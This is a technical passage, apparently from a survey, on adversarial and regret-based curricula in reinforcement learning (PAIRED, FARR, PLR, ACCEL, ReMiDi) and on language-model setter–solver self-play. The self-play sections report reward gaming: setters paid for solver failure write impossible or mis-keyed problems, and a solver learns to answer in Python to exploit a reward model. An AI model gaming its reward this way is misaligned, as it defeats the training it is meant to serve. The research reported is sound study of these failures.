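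In another experiment, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled another car's acceleration. Within about 20 iterations, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane before the merging car could enter it. From then on, the protagonist always ran into the end of the ramp and got the lowest possible reward. With η = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and continue straight to the far lane, out of the other car's way.

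Part of the improvement came from how the protagonist learns. The method treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower replies. The protagonist leads, and its updates account for how the adversary's best reply will shift. In the lander task, this made training steadier than ordinary alternating updates with the same objective. However, the method requires a matrix of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters, or 100 million entries for a network of 10,000 parameters. It must also keep retraining the second agent as the adversary changes.

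### A penalty for infeasible levels

A weight trades solvability against difficulty. Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the method that Lanier and colleagues built for problems like their warehouse robot, makes solvability a condition instead. The designer names a return λ, and a level is feasible if some policy can earn at least that much on it:

$$\mathcal{F}_\lambda = \{\, L : \max_{\pi} J(\pi, L) \ge \lambda \,\}$$

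The game stays zero-sum, but its payoff to the protagonist becomes

$$J_\lambda(\pi, L) = \begin{cases} J(\pi, L) & \text{if } L \in \mathcal{F}_\lambda \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is larger than any return the protagonist could earn. The adversary therefore does worse with an infeasible level than with any feasible one, whatever the protagonist does. It follows that no saddle point includes an infeasible level, provided that at least one level is feasible. Solving the penalised game gives a saddle point of the game restricted to feasible levels, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which levels those are.

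The game with three cabinets shows the effect. The payoffs below are invented, but the threshold λ = 1 and the penalty $C$ = 500 come from the paper.

| Protagonist | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get the bowl | 3 | 1 | −1 | 500 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In the original game, the protagonist never tries, because any attempt loses when the bowl is behind the locked door. No policy earns 1 when the bowl is in the locked cabinet, so that cabinet is infeasible and the penalty applies. With the penalty, the adversary's best choice is the middle cabinet, and the protagonist always tries.

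### Jumping into the lava

Lava World is a 5-by-5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal anywhere except the protagonist's starting square. The protagonist loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there.

The minimax adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, so the protagonist learned to jump into the lava at once, which loses 15 points, rather than search the platform, which loses 20. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour because most of the possible goal squares are lava. Training on regret produced mostly reachable goals, but not in the proportions needed for the best worst-case performance.

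FARR used a threshold of λ = −10. Every policy loses at least 15 points when the goal is in lava, so all those levels became infeasible, and the protagonist learned to search the platform. FARR's worst result over the reachable goals was better than that of the other three methods.

Lanier and colleagues then tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, with random sideways pushes on the robot's torso. The adversary set the two parameters of the distribution the pushes were drawn from, and some settings made progress virtually impossible. For each robot, they tried three thresholds and compared the worst average reward over the feasible settings. The minimax adversary consistently chose settings outside the feasible set, and learning failed. FARR did well at every threshold. Domain randomization and regret sometimes did about as well, for example on Hopper at the highest threshold,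 but in other cases their policies performed poorly in some feasible setting.

These results took a lot of computation because FARR decides whether a level is feasible by training a separate evaluator on it, with the same algorithm and settings as the protagonist. Each round added one protagonist policy and three new levels, so three of every four policies FARR trained were evaluators. An experiment with one of the robots took about 72 hours. To check the results, the researchers trained another seven policies on each of 121 settings to find out which were really feasible.

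FARR drew new levels at random and then calculated the best mixture of those it had, so its adversary didn't learn to build levels. This works when a level is defined by one square or two numbers, but random draws would rarely find the most instructive layouts in a large maze. When the researchers instead trained the protagonist, adversary and evaluator together in Lava World, the policies cycled without converging.

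### What the threshold leaves out

A threshold of $q \ge 0.5$ excludes two of the four levels, the sealed goal and the long maze. The adversary then picks the maze with a door, where the protagonist fails 70% of the time. This is also the level with the highest bound on the training signal, 0.46.

Removing the sealed goal also breaks the tie between policies. The best policy for the hardest remaining level solves it 80% of the time. If the protagonist can tell the two remaining levels apart, every minimax policy solves each of them at least 80% of the time.

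Excluding the long maze is more doubtful. The 0.2 figure comes from an evaluator with a limited training budget, and a longer run might have reached 0.9. The designer may be right to leave the maze out if no policy can do better than 0.2. But FARR trains only one evaluator per level, so the maze stays out even if practice on other levels would later have let the protagonist master it.

The maze with 20 forks is an extreme case of the same problem. It is feasible by definition, but the evaluator starts as a beginner and would almost certainly fail, so FARR would mark it as infeasible. The protagonist would then avoid a task it can't yet learn from, but the guarantee would no longer cover the maze.

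Later work looks for more efficient ways to keep the adversary within solvable tasks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driving adversary that always chooses an extreme snowstorm and a high speed, so the car never learns to drive in good weather. Its method searches for the largest feasible set of conditions while training a policy to stay safe across that set. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that an adversary restricted to solvable traffic scenarios produced better driving policies than an unrestricted one. The complete method, which also selects scenarios by the policy's predicted chance of success, reached its target crash rate in 564,274 steps, 40.6% fewer than ordinary adversarial training.

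### Leaving part of the reward within reach

A threshold accepts or rejects a whole level, even if only one spot in it is dangerous. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from strong interference on open ground, but the same interference makes the bridge impossible to cross, and the whole task becomes unsolvable if there is no other route.

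Their rule adjusts the attack to each state and action. Let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best expected return from there without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best under the strongest permitted attack, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ the best under the attack actually used. For a chosen fraction φ, the attack must satisfy

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \varphi\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

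If the normal value is 100, the worst value is 20 and φ is 0.6, a good policy must still be able to earn 68. This limit permits a strong attack on open ground but only a weak one on the bridge.

The fraction also determines how much the agent will give up for safety. If attacks reach the limit, the agent prefers a safer route when the route's worst-case advantage exceeds φ/(1 − φ) times its disadvantage in normal conditions. At φ = 0.6, the advantage must be more than 1.5 times the disadvantage. If the strongest permitted attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route has a worst-case advantage. The agent then learns to recover from interference but has no reason to avoid the bridge.

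In a small grid world with known rules, robust value iteration made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With φ = 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still took the uncertainty into account. The calculation is harder than ordinary robust planning because the permitted attacks depend on the best policy against them. Schott and colleagues could guarantee only a locally stable solution.

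With neural networks, nobody knows the best policy, so the method uses a slightly lagged copy of the protagonist instead. A critic predicts the copy's return at 40 strengths of attack, and the method finds the strongest attack that leaves the copy with enough of its return. It then draws the actual strength at random so that about 99% of attacks stay below that limit. Because the limit depends on what the protagonist could do a moment ago rather than on what an ideal policy could do, it rises as the protagonist improves, which makes the rule closer to a curriculum than its definition suggests.

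The main experiment used HalfCheetah and attacks that distorted the robot's observations. After 30 million steps of further training, fractions φ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave strong results at all the attack strengths tested, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were robust over a wider range, but scored lower than the φ = 0.6 agent at every strength, including zero. Under two other kinds of attack, some of the simpler agents did slightly better at particular strengths. The evidence is limited to three training runs per setting on one robot, with no tests of attacks on the dynamics.

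### Aiming for a 30% win rate

To match the difficulty to the protagonist's skill, the designer can also directly control how often the adversary wins. Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, trained a simulated drone and a robotic arm on a ship to meet in mid-air. An adversary steered the wind, and a separate rule set the strength of the random turbulence added to it. After each batch of episodes, the turbulence grew by 5% if the adversary had won less than 20% of them and shrank by 5% if it had won more than 40%. Fixed limits kept the turbulence physically plausible.

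When the adversary wins 30% of the time, the solve rate is 70%, where the bound on the training signal is close to its maximum. The baseline used the same four training stages but replaced the adversary with random wind. The table shows each method's median success rates over ten training runs. Training covered conditions up to sea state 5.

| Sea state | Adversarial wind | Random wind |
|---|---|---|
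| 0 | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 7 | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 45.9% |

The two methods were about equal in familiar conditions and at sea state 7, but adversarial training led by 14 points in the two roughest seas. It also reduced crashes there by about 14 points, though landings were slower. The lead is more impressive because the test wind was the random kind that the baseline had trained on. But the baseline may have been weak, since policies trained only at sea state 4, with no adversary and no stages, had median results between those of the two methods in the rougher seas.

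It is also doubtful that the win-rate target contributed much. By the end of training, the drone and arm succeeded 90.8% of the time, so the adversary won at most 9.2% of episodes, well below its target. The rule would therefore have kept raising the turbulence until it reached its fixed limit. From then on, the adversary was probably working under an ordinary fixed budget, and its advantage over random wind came from how it steered.

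An adversary can also meet a target for its average win rate without providing any useful training. If 30% of a maze builder's levels have unreachable goals and the protagonist always solves the other 70%, the adversary wins as often as Nguyen and colleagues intended, but the protagonist learns nothing from any of the levels. This is unlikely to happen with wind, because turbulence makes all episodes harder or easier together. An adversary that builds each level separately needs a score for each one.

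## Paying the adversary for regret or learnability

A useful score must be low both for mazes the protagonist always solves and for mazes nobody can solve. Dennis and colleagues proposed regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the protagonist's. Later researchers also used learnability, $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the protagonist's solve rate $p$. Neither score rewards an adversary for sealing off the goal.

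### The PAIRED algorithm

PAIRED is short for "protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design". The antagonist's return stands in for the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. The protagonist, antagonist and adversary all start with random parameters. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the level several times, separately.
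3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their policies to raise this number, and the protagonist updates its policy to lower it.

Jiang and colleagues describe a simpler version of the last step, in which each agent maximises its own return. The aim is the same, because neither agent can affect the other's return on a given level.

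If the goal is sealed off, both agents get zero reward and so does the adversary. The adversary also gets almost no reward for a room that both agents solve easily. It gets a substantial reward only for a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist often fails. Once the protagonist has learned to solve that level, the regret disappears and the adversary has to find another. In the maze experiments, the adversary's mazes started with few blocks and short routes and gradually became harder.

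Dennis and colleagues compared the antagonist's best try with the protagonist's average because this made the adversary's reward less noisy. It also has a side effect. Suppose that success pays 1, failure pays 0, and both agents have the same solve rate $p$. With $n$ tries each, the expected estimate is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p$$

For two tries this is exactly $p(1-p)$. So even when the antagonist is no better than the protagonist, the adversary has a reason to build levels of medium difficulty. But the estimate counts luck as skill. If a door opens at random half the time, the regret is zero because no policy can do better, but with four tries per agent the estimate is 0.44.

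### Why the easiest unsolved level pays most

In the maze, reaching the goal at step $M$ out of a maximum of $T$ gives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, so faster solutions score higher. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails on two levels. The antagonist solves one in 25 steps, for a reward of 0.91, and the other in 150, for 0.46. The adversary's reward is therefore about twice as high for the easier level. Without the bonus for speed, both levels would give the adversary the same reward of 1.

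Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a student can do alone.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

By the success theorem, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is wide enough. Let successes pay between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ and failures between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The gap must satisfy

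$$S_{\max} - S_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < S_{\min} - F_{\max}$$

The maze doesn't meet the first of these inequalities. The reward is between 0.1 and 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the spread among successes is 0.9, while the gap between a failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. Suppose a fast policy scores 0.95 on level A and fails on level B, a thorough one scores 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, and no policy scores above 0.95 on A or 0.2 on B. The fast policy's largest regret is 0.2 and the thorough policy's is 0.35, so minimax regret selects the policy that fails on B. The large bonus for speed makes the adversary better at guiding learning but removes the guarantee. A smaller bonus would restore the guarantee if the reward for the slowest success were more than half the reward for the fastest.

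The equilibrium theorem assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three players can gain by changing its policy alone, and that the adversary and the antagonist couldn't gain by changing theirs together. These two then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, with regret as the payoff. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the protagonist's policy achieves minimax regret, the smallest possible worst-case regret.

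Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail, since training with several learners may not converge and the adversary and antagonist may not coordinate. A second result shows that even without coordination, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at any Nash equilibrium, because it could always copy the antagonist and reduce the regret to zero.

This weaker guarantee can hold even when the agents have learned nothing. If both agents stay put and the adversary seals off the goal, neither agent can earn anything by moving, and the adversary can't create regret between two agents that never move, so this is an equilibrium. The adversary and antagonist could both gain by switching together to an open room and a policy that searches it, but neither gains by switching alone.

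### When the antagonist is no help

Something similar may have happened with the maze builder that filled the grid square by square, since its early mazes were probably mostly impossible. Both agents earn the same return on an impossible maze, so the regret is zero. PAIRED therefore removes the reward for unsolvable levels, but an adversary that builds almost nothing else has little to learn from. Dennis and colleagues suggest designing the adversary so that its random choices often produce solvable levels.

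They also suspected that an antagonist could get stuck and stop improving, which would limit how hard the levels could become. To prevent this, they tried treating the better of two agents as the antagonist, and also tried a population of agents, with regret measured as the best agent's return minus the average. Agents from both versions solved hard test mazes that agents trained with minimax or randomization had failed to solve, but neither version did as well as the original. They attribute this to the adversary being unable to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

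An antagonist that keeps learning can still lack the same skills as the protagonist. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested PAIRED on mazes where the agent may need to fetch a key to open a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so it probably hasn't learned to use the key either, and mazes that require the key give the adversary no reward. PAIRED agents did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key, although they did as well as agents trained with randomization in ordinary mazes.

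### Regret and learnability side by side

The table gives scores for the four familiar levels, with regret calculated from the best achievable solve rate $q$. The last two rows add the maze with 20 forks and the door that opens at random.

| Level | $p$ | $q$ | Minimax $1-p$ | Regret $q-p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Maze with a door | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
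| Long maze | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with 20 forks | 0.000001 | 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Random door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Of the first four levels, the maze with a door has the highest regret, the highest learnability and the highest bound on the training signal. The long maze is second in regret because the protagonist has more room to improve there, while the open room is second in learnability because the protagonist's results vary more there.

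Regret and learnability each favor a different one of the added levels. An adversary rewarded for true regret would give a beginner the 20-fork maze, as a minimax adversary might. PAIRED avoids this because its antagonist is also a learner and would fail there too. The antagonist's weakness helps here, because with a perfect antagonist the adversary would be rewarded for levels far beyond the protagonist's reach. An adversary rewarded for learnability avoids the 20-fork maze without needing an antagonist, but it chooses the random door, where there is nothing to learn.

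### Searching for levels instead of building them

Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids the difficulties of training an adversary by storing high-scoring random levels. Jiang and colleagues point out that PLR can respond faster than PAIRED, whose adversary changes only through gradual updates to its network.

When the method picks a level from its store, it usually weights each level by one over its rank. It also reserves a share of its picks for levels it hasn't used recently, because their scores may be out of date. With typical settings of 8,000 stored levels and 30% of picks reserved, the top-ranked level gets about 7% of the training on stored levels.

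In the original version, the protagonist also learned from the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that this weakens the guarantee. If a fraction $x$ of training uses levels chosen for maximum regret and the rest uses random levels, the protagonist's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within

$$2(1-x)(J_{\max} - J_{\min})$$

of the lowest possible, where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are bounds on the return. With half of training on random levels, this margin is the entire range of returns, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In their robust version, the protagonist only tries out the random levels and learns exclusively from the store. The margin is then zero, and the agents also did better on new mazes and racetracks despite learning from less data.

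Because ACCEL also edits levels, it can turn an easy level into a hard one through many small changes, whereas PLR would have to sample the hard level directly.

Sampling for learnability (SFL) works like PLR but scores levels by their learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's solve rate on the level. In a typical configuration, it draws 25,000 random levels every 100 updates, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and uses them for half of training. This selection takes a lot of compute because estimating a solve rate requires many attempts per level.

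The solve rate can also make a level look too hard when the agent simply isn't trying to solve it. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new levels for Craftax, a survival game with a long series of achievements. The game gives small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and agents collected these instead of pursuing a level's goal. They fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return on the full game. To choose which level the language model should build on, they looked for levels that the agent solved at least half the time but whose existing variants it solved less than a quarter of the time. Among these, they favoured levels with high learnability. The complete system achieved a 17% higher average return than the best rival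 method and sometimes won late-game fights that the others never won.

### Estimating regret without an antagonist

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret another way. The two common estimates use the critic, the network that predicts the protagonist's return from each state.

Positive value loss averages the advantage estimates over a run, counting negative ones as zero. It is high when the protagonist does better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the protagonist has ever had on the level and subtracts the critic's prediction, averaged over the run:

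$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr)$$

Positive value loss and MaxMC are both close to learnability in an idealised case. Suppose a level comes down to one decision and the critic knows the solve rate $p$ exactly. A success then beats the prediction by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$, so the average positive value loss is $p(1-p)$, which is learnability. After $n$ tries, the expected MaxMC score is $1-(1-p)^n-p$, the same expression as for PAIRED with two equally skilled agents. This score equals learnability after two tries and approaches the minimax payoff $1-p$ as $n$ grows, except on levels the protagonist can never solve. If the solve rates stayed the same, MaxMC would score the maze with a door higher for the first 27 tries and the long maze higher after that.

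Mitsides and colleagues report that Rutherford and colleagues (2024) found little correlation in practice between either estimate and learnability. One likely reason is that the critic's predictions don't match each level's solve rate $p$. If it predicts 0.5 for every level, positive value loss becomes $0.5p$, which is highest for levels the protagonist always solves. This fits the criticism in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both estimates favour levels with a high success rate.

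The paper proposes an alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), which looks for promising moments that the protagonist wasted. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of a run, 0.8 near the goal, and 0.1 after a wrong turn. If the critic is right and nothing in the environment is random, another policy could repeat the moves up to the best moment and go on to average 0.8. The regret is therefore at least 0.4. In general,

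$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \max_t \Bigl( r_1 + \beta r_2 + \dots + \beta^{t-1} r_t + \beta^t V(s_t) \Bigr) - V(s_0)$$

The final score averages similar comparisons over the whole run and is zero if the protagonist has never solved the level. In a random environment the inequality may not hold, because the protagonist may have reached the promising state by luck.

The table shows how often the trained agents solved new test levels, averaged over eight runs. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes onto marked squares. DEGen is a trained adversary that fills in the maze as the agent explores it, so the adversary learns more quickly which choices raised the score.

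| Method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
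| DEGen | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

Choosing training levels by a poor score can work worse than choosing them at random. In mazes with a key, agents trained using PLR with positive value loss solved 3% of the tests, against 52% for agents trained on random levels. MNA helped greatly in these mazes, but in Sokoban it lowered ACCEL's result from 51% to 21%. The proposed explanation is that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard, so a score that favours hard levels is less useful. Agents trained with learnability sampling solved almost nothing in Sokoban, perhaps because so few random levels had a solve rate above zero. ACCEL, by contrast, can start with one box and add others.

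The same paper also shows that the way an adversary builds matters a lot, because the right reward is of little use if the adversary can't work out which of its choices earned it. With a trained adversary that used MNA but completed each maze before the agent entered it, the agent reached only 34% in ordinary mazes, far below DEGen's 96% and even below randomization.

DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. On 21-by-21 mazes with a key, it reached 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL with the same score, because random search rarely finds a large maze in which the key matters. But its training runs took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR, so for small mazes the few extra points may not be worth the extra time.

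### Regret that no training can remove

A better estimate of regret doesn't help if the protagonist can't reduce the regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The protagonist can't see which arm, and gets 1 for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy that chose the correct arm would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1 however long the protagonist trains.

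In the same example, the reward for reaching the goal in an ordinary maze is 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret ends up building only T-mazes, half with the goal on each side, and the protagonist may never learn to navigate. The paper calls this regret stagnation. As with the sealed goal, nothing the protagonist learns can reduce the adversary's reward. Learnability doesn't solve the problem either, because a protagonist that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives a T-maze the highest possible score of 0.25.

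The same effect appears in a game with 64 levers. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives −1. The adversary decides whether to show the protagonist which lever is correct, and all rewards are ten times as large if it hides the answer. When training used exact regret, the answer was almost always hidden. Agents learned to guess as well as possible, succeeding about once in 64 tries, but they did badly even when the answer was shown. Both this policy and one that also uses the visible answers have the smallest possible worst-case regret, so minimax regret does not favor either one.

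The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games, starting with ordinary minimax regret. It then holds the protagonist's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and minimises the worst regret on the rest. Each further round repeats these steps on the remaining levels. The overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum, and the worst regret on the levels not yet chosen never increases from one round to the next.

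The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk with altered motor commands. On others it had to perform a particular action without being told which, for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the robot's average return over ten runs when it then had to walk with nothing altered.

| Adversary's score | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
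| Regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Regret, refined by ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Regret did no better than minimax here, because both adversaries chose mainly the guessing levels. But the researchers designed these tests to have regret that no policy could remove. They say stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy could do well on every level. Inaccurate regret estimates may also have hidden the stagnation. MaxMC, for instance, compares the protagonist only with its own best result. ReMiDi requires checking whether two levels can look the same to the protagonist, which is easy in these small worlds but may be impractical elsewhere.

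### Regret is no substitute for a guarantee

Even with perfect estimates and no stagnation, minimising regret doesn't give the best worst-case return. Suppose a drone must choose a route before it knows whether there will be wind, and can finish the trip either way.

| Route | Calm | Windy | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sheltered | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

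Minimax regret favours the direct route, because the sheltered one gives up 40 in calm weather. But an operator who needs a return of at least 40 in any weather has to take the sheltered route. Randomising doesn't resolve the conflict, because the mixture with the smallest worst-case regret takes the direct route two thirds of the time and earns only 26.7 on average in wind.

This is why Lanier and colleagues kept the minimax objective for their warehouse robot and penalised infeasible levels, rather than switching to regret.

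### A learner that stops learning

A suitable level that scores well is still no use if the protagonist can't learn from it. Mediratta and colleagues found an example in a racing game where PAIRED's adversary draws the track. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist could drive but the protagonist couldn't, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, yet they still produced regret, so the adversary had no incentive to change them. After 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track. These were the easy, unsolved levels that regret is supposed to favour, but the protagonist had apparently learned such bad habits from the first tracks that it couldn't benefit.

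Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, looked for a similar problem in much longer training. They trained agents with PLR for 2 billion steps on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. On the most complex tasks, the networks' weights grew the most, the critic got worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones, and the networks' internal representations became less varied. Positive value loss stayed high on the stored levels even though their learnability was low. The paper interprets this as PLR continuing to prioritize levels the agent couldn't learn from. That interpretation is doubtful because, according to the listed settings, PLR ranked levels by MaxMC, not positive value loss.

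The interventions are more convincing. Obando-Ceron and colleagues capped the size of the critic's weights and had the critic predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number, without changing the rules for choosing levels. These changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL and learnability sampling, and the levels that PLR selected stayed about as complex as before. When they extended PLR training on the simplest tasks from 2 to 5 billion steps, the unmodified agent's return fell while the modified agent's kept rising. The changes also helped when agents collected experience from only 128 environments at once instead of the usual 2,048.

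Domain randomization improved as well, so adaptive choice of levels can't be the only cause of the decline. But the decline does mean that a comparison of two curricula may depend on when training stops. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of curriculum methods are limits of the agents researchers used to test them.

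## Language models that set problems for each other

Language models can also set problems for each other, as the maze builder does for the maze solver. One role, the setter, writes a maths question or a coding task, and the other, the solver, tries it several times. The two roles are often the same network with different instructions. The appeal is that training no longer depends on problems written by people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes several of these systems with a single objective and notes that they reward the two roles differently.

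A setter rewarded only for the solver's failures can succeed without writing any useful problems. It can write an impossible problem, like a maze with the goal walled off. It can leave out a detail, so that the solver has to guess what the question means. It can also attach a wrong answer to a good question, so that the marking program rejects every correct solution. Wrong answers can do more harm than sealed mazes, because a solver learns nothing from a sealed maze, but if it sometimes makes the same mistake as the answer key, training reinforces that mistake.

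### Five rewards for a setter

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explicit minimax game in which the setter tries to lower the solver's score. Other systems reward the setter for problems that the solver solves only some of the time. The tasks are puzzles about short programs in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and maths questions in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the setter plants bugs in real software for the solver to repair. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the setter adds misleading hints to existing problems instead of writing new ones.

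In the table, $p$ is the share of the solver's tries that succeed, and $a$ is the share of its answers that match its most common answer.

| System | Setter's reward | If the solver always fails | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play, zero-sum version | Minus the solver's average score | The maximum | At total failure |
| Absolute Zero | $1-p$, but 0 if $p$ is 0 or 1 | 0 | Just above $p=0$ |
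| Self-play SWE-RL | $1-1.8p$, but −0.8 if $p$ is 0 or 1 | −0.8 | Just above $p=0$ |
| R-Zero | 1 minus twice the distance between $a$ and ½ | Anything from 0 to 1 | At $a=½$ |
| Seirênes | $p$ without the hint minus $p$ with it | 0, if it also fails without the hint | Always right without the hint, never with it |

Only R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, and it measures how often the solver's answers agree with each other, not how often they are correct. A solver that is always wrong can still earn the setter full reward by splitting its answers evenly between two wrong answers.

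Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for the lowest solve rate above zero. Sampling partly reconciles the two, because a very hard task usually produces no successes at all and so earns nothing. If the true solve rate is $p$ and the solver has $n$ tries, the expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

This reward has the same formula as PAIRED's estimate of regret when its two agents are equally skilled. With eight tries, it peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. For valid bugs, the reward in self-play SWE-RL is 1.8 times this reward, minus 0.8, so the two formulas rank tasks identically.

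### A setter paid for failure alone

Language Self-Play includes something close to an ablation in which the setter is rewarded only when the solver does badly. Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to follow instructions, and a separate reward model scored the answers. In the zero-sum version, the setter's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, and a penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged the setter from writing gibberish.

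The full version added a quality score from 0 to 7, which included points for a clear request and a useful answer. Both players received this score, so the game was no longer zero-sum. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Llama model. An unchanged model would win about a third of these comparisons, tie a third and lose a third.

| Starting model | Win rate at the start | After training on failure alone | After training with the quality score |
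|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on existing prompts | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

When training started from the original model, the failure reward did almost as well as the full version. It made the model that had already been through reinforcement learning slightly worse, while the full version improved it.

Learning didn't collapse as it had in the mazes, probably because the reward wasn't sparse. A reward model can score one answer to an impossible request higher than another, so the solver can still improve its answers. The requests did become closer to impossible as training went on. One sampled at iteration 500 was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. By iteration 1,000, the setter was requesting a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank.

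Kuba and colleagues also found that some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the solver had learned to answer most requests in Python because an earlier reward model gave those answers high scores. The quality score was meant to prevent such behaviour, but it changed both the solver's reward and the setter's, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from giving the setter a better incentive.

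### Making sure there is an answer

A path search can show whether a maze is solvable, but no comparable test exists for questions in ordinary language. Some systems avoid this problem by building each task from a known solution.

In Absolute Zero, the setter writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must either predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. Both tasks have a solution because the program has already been run. Absolute Zero also rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs when run twice. The second check excludes most programs with random outputs, though one that picks between two outputs by a coin toss would pass it half the time.

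Wei and colleagues start with working software. The setter introduces a bug, and automatic checks confirm that tests which used to pass now fail. Undoing the setter's change always fixes the bug, so every valid bug has a solution.

A task with a guaranteed solution can still be useless for training. A program might scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver could recover the input only by luck, as in the maze with 20 forks. Absolute Zero's third kind of task, in which the solver reconstructs a program from a few examples, can be ambiguous. Many programs fit any set of examples, so the setter adds a description, but nothing checks that the description is clear. If it leaves four equally plausible programs, the solver guesses right a quarter of the time, and with eight tries the setter's expected reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum.

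### When the solver marks its own work

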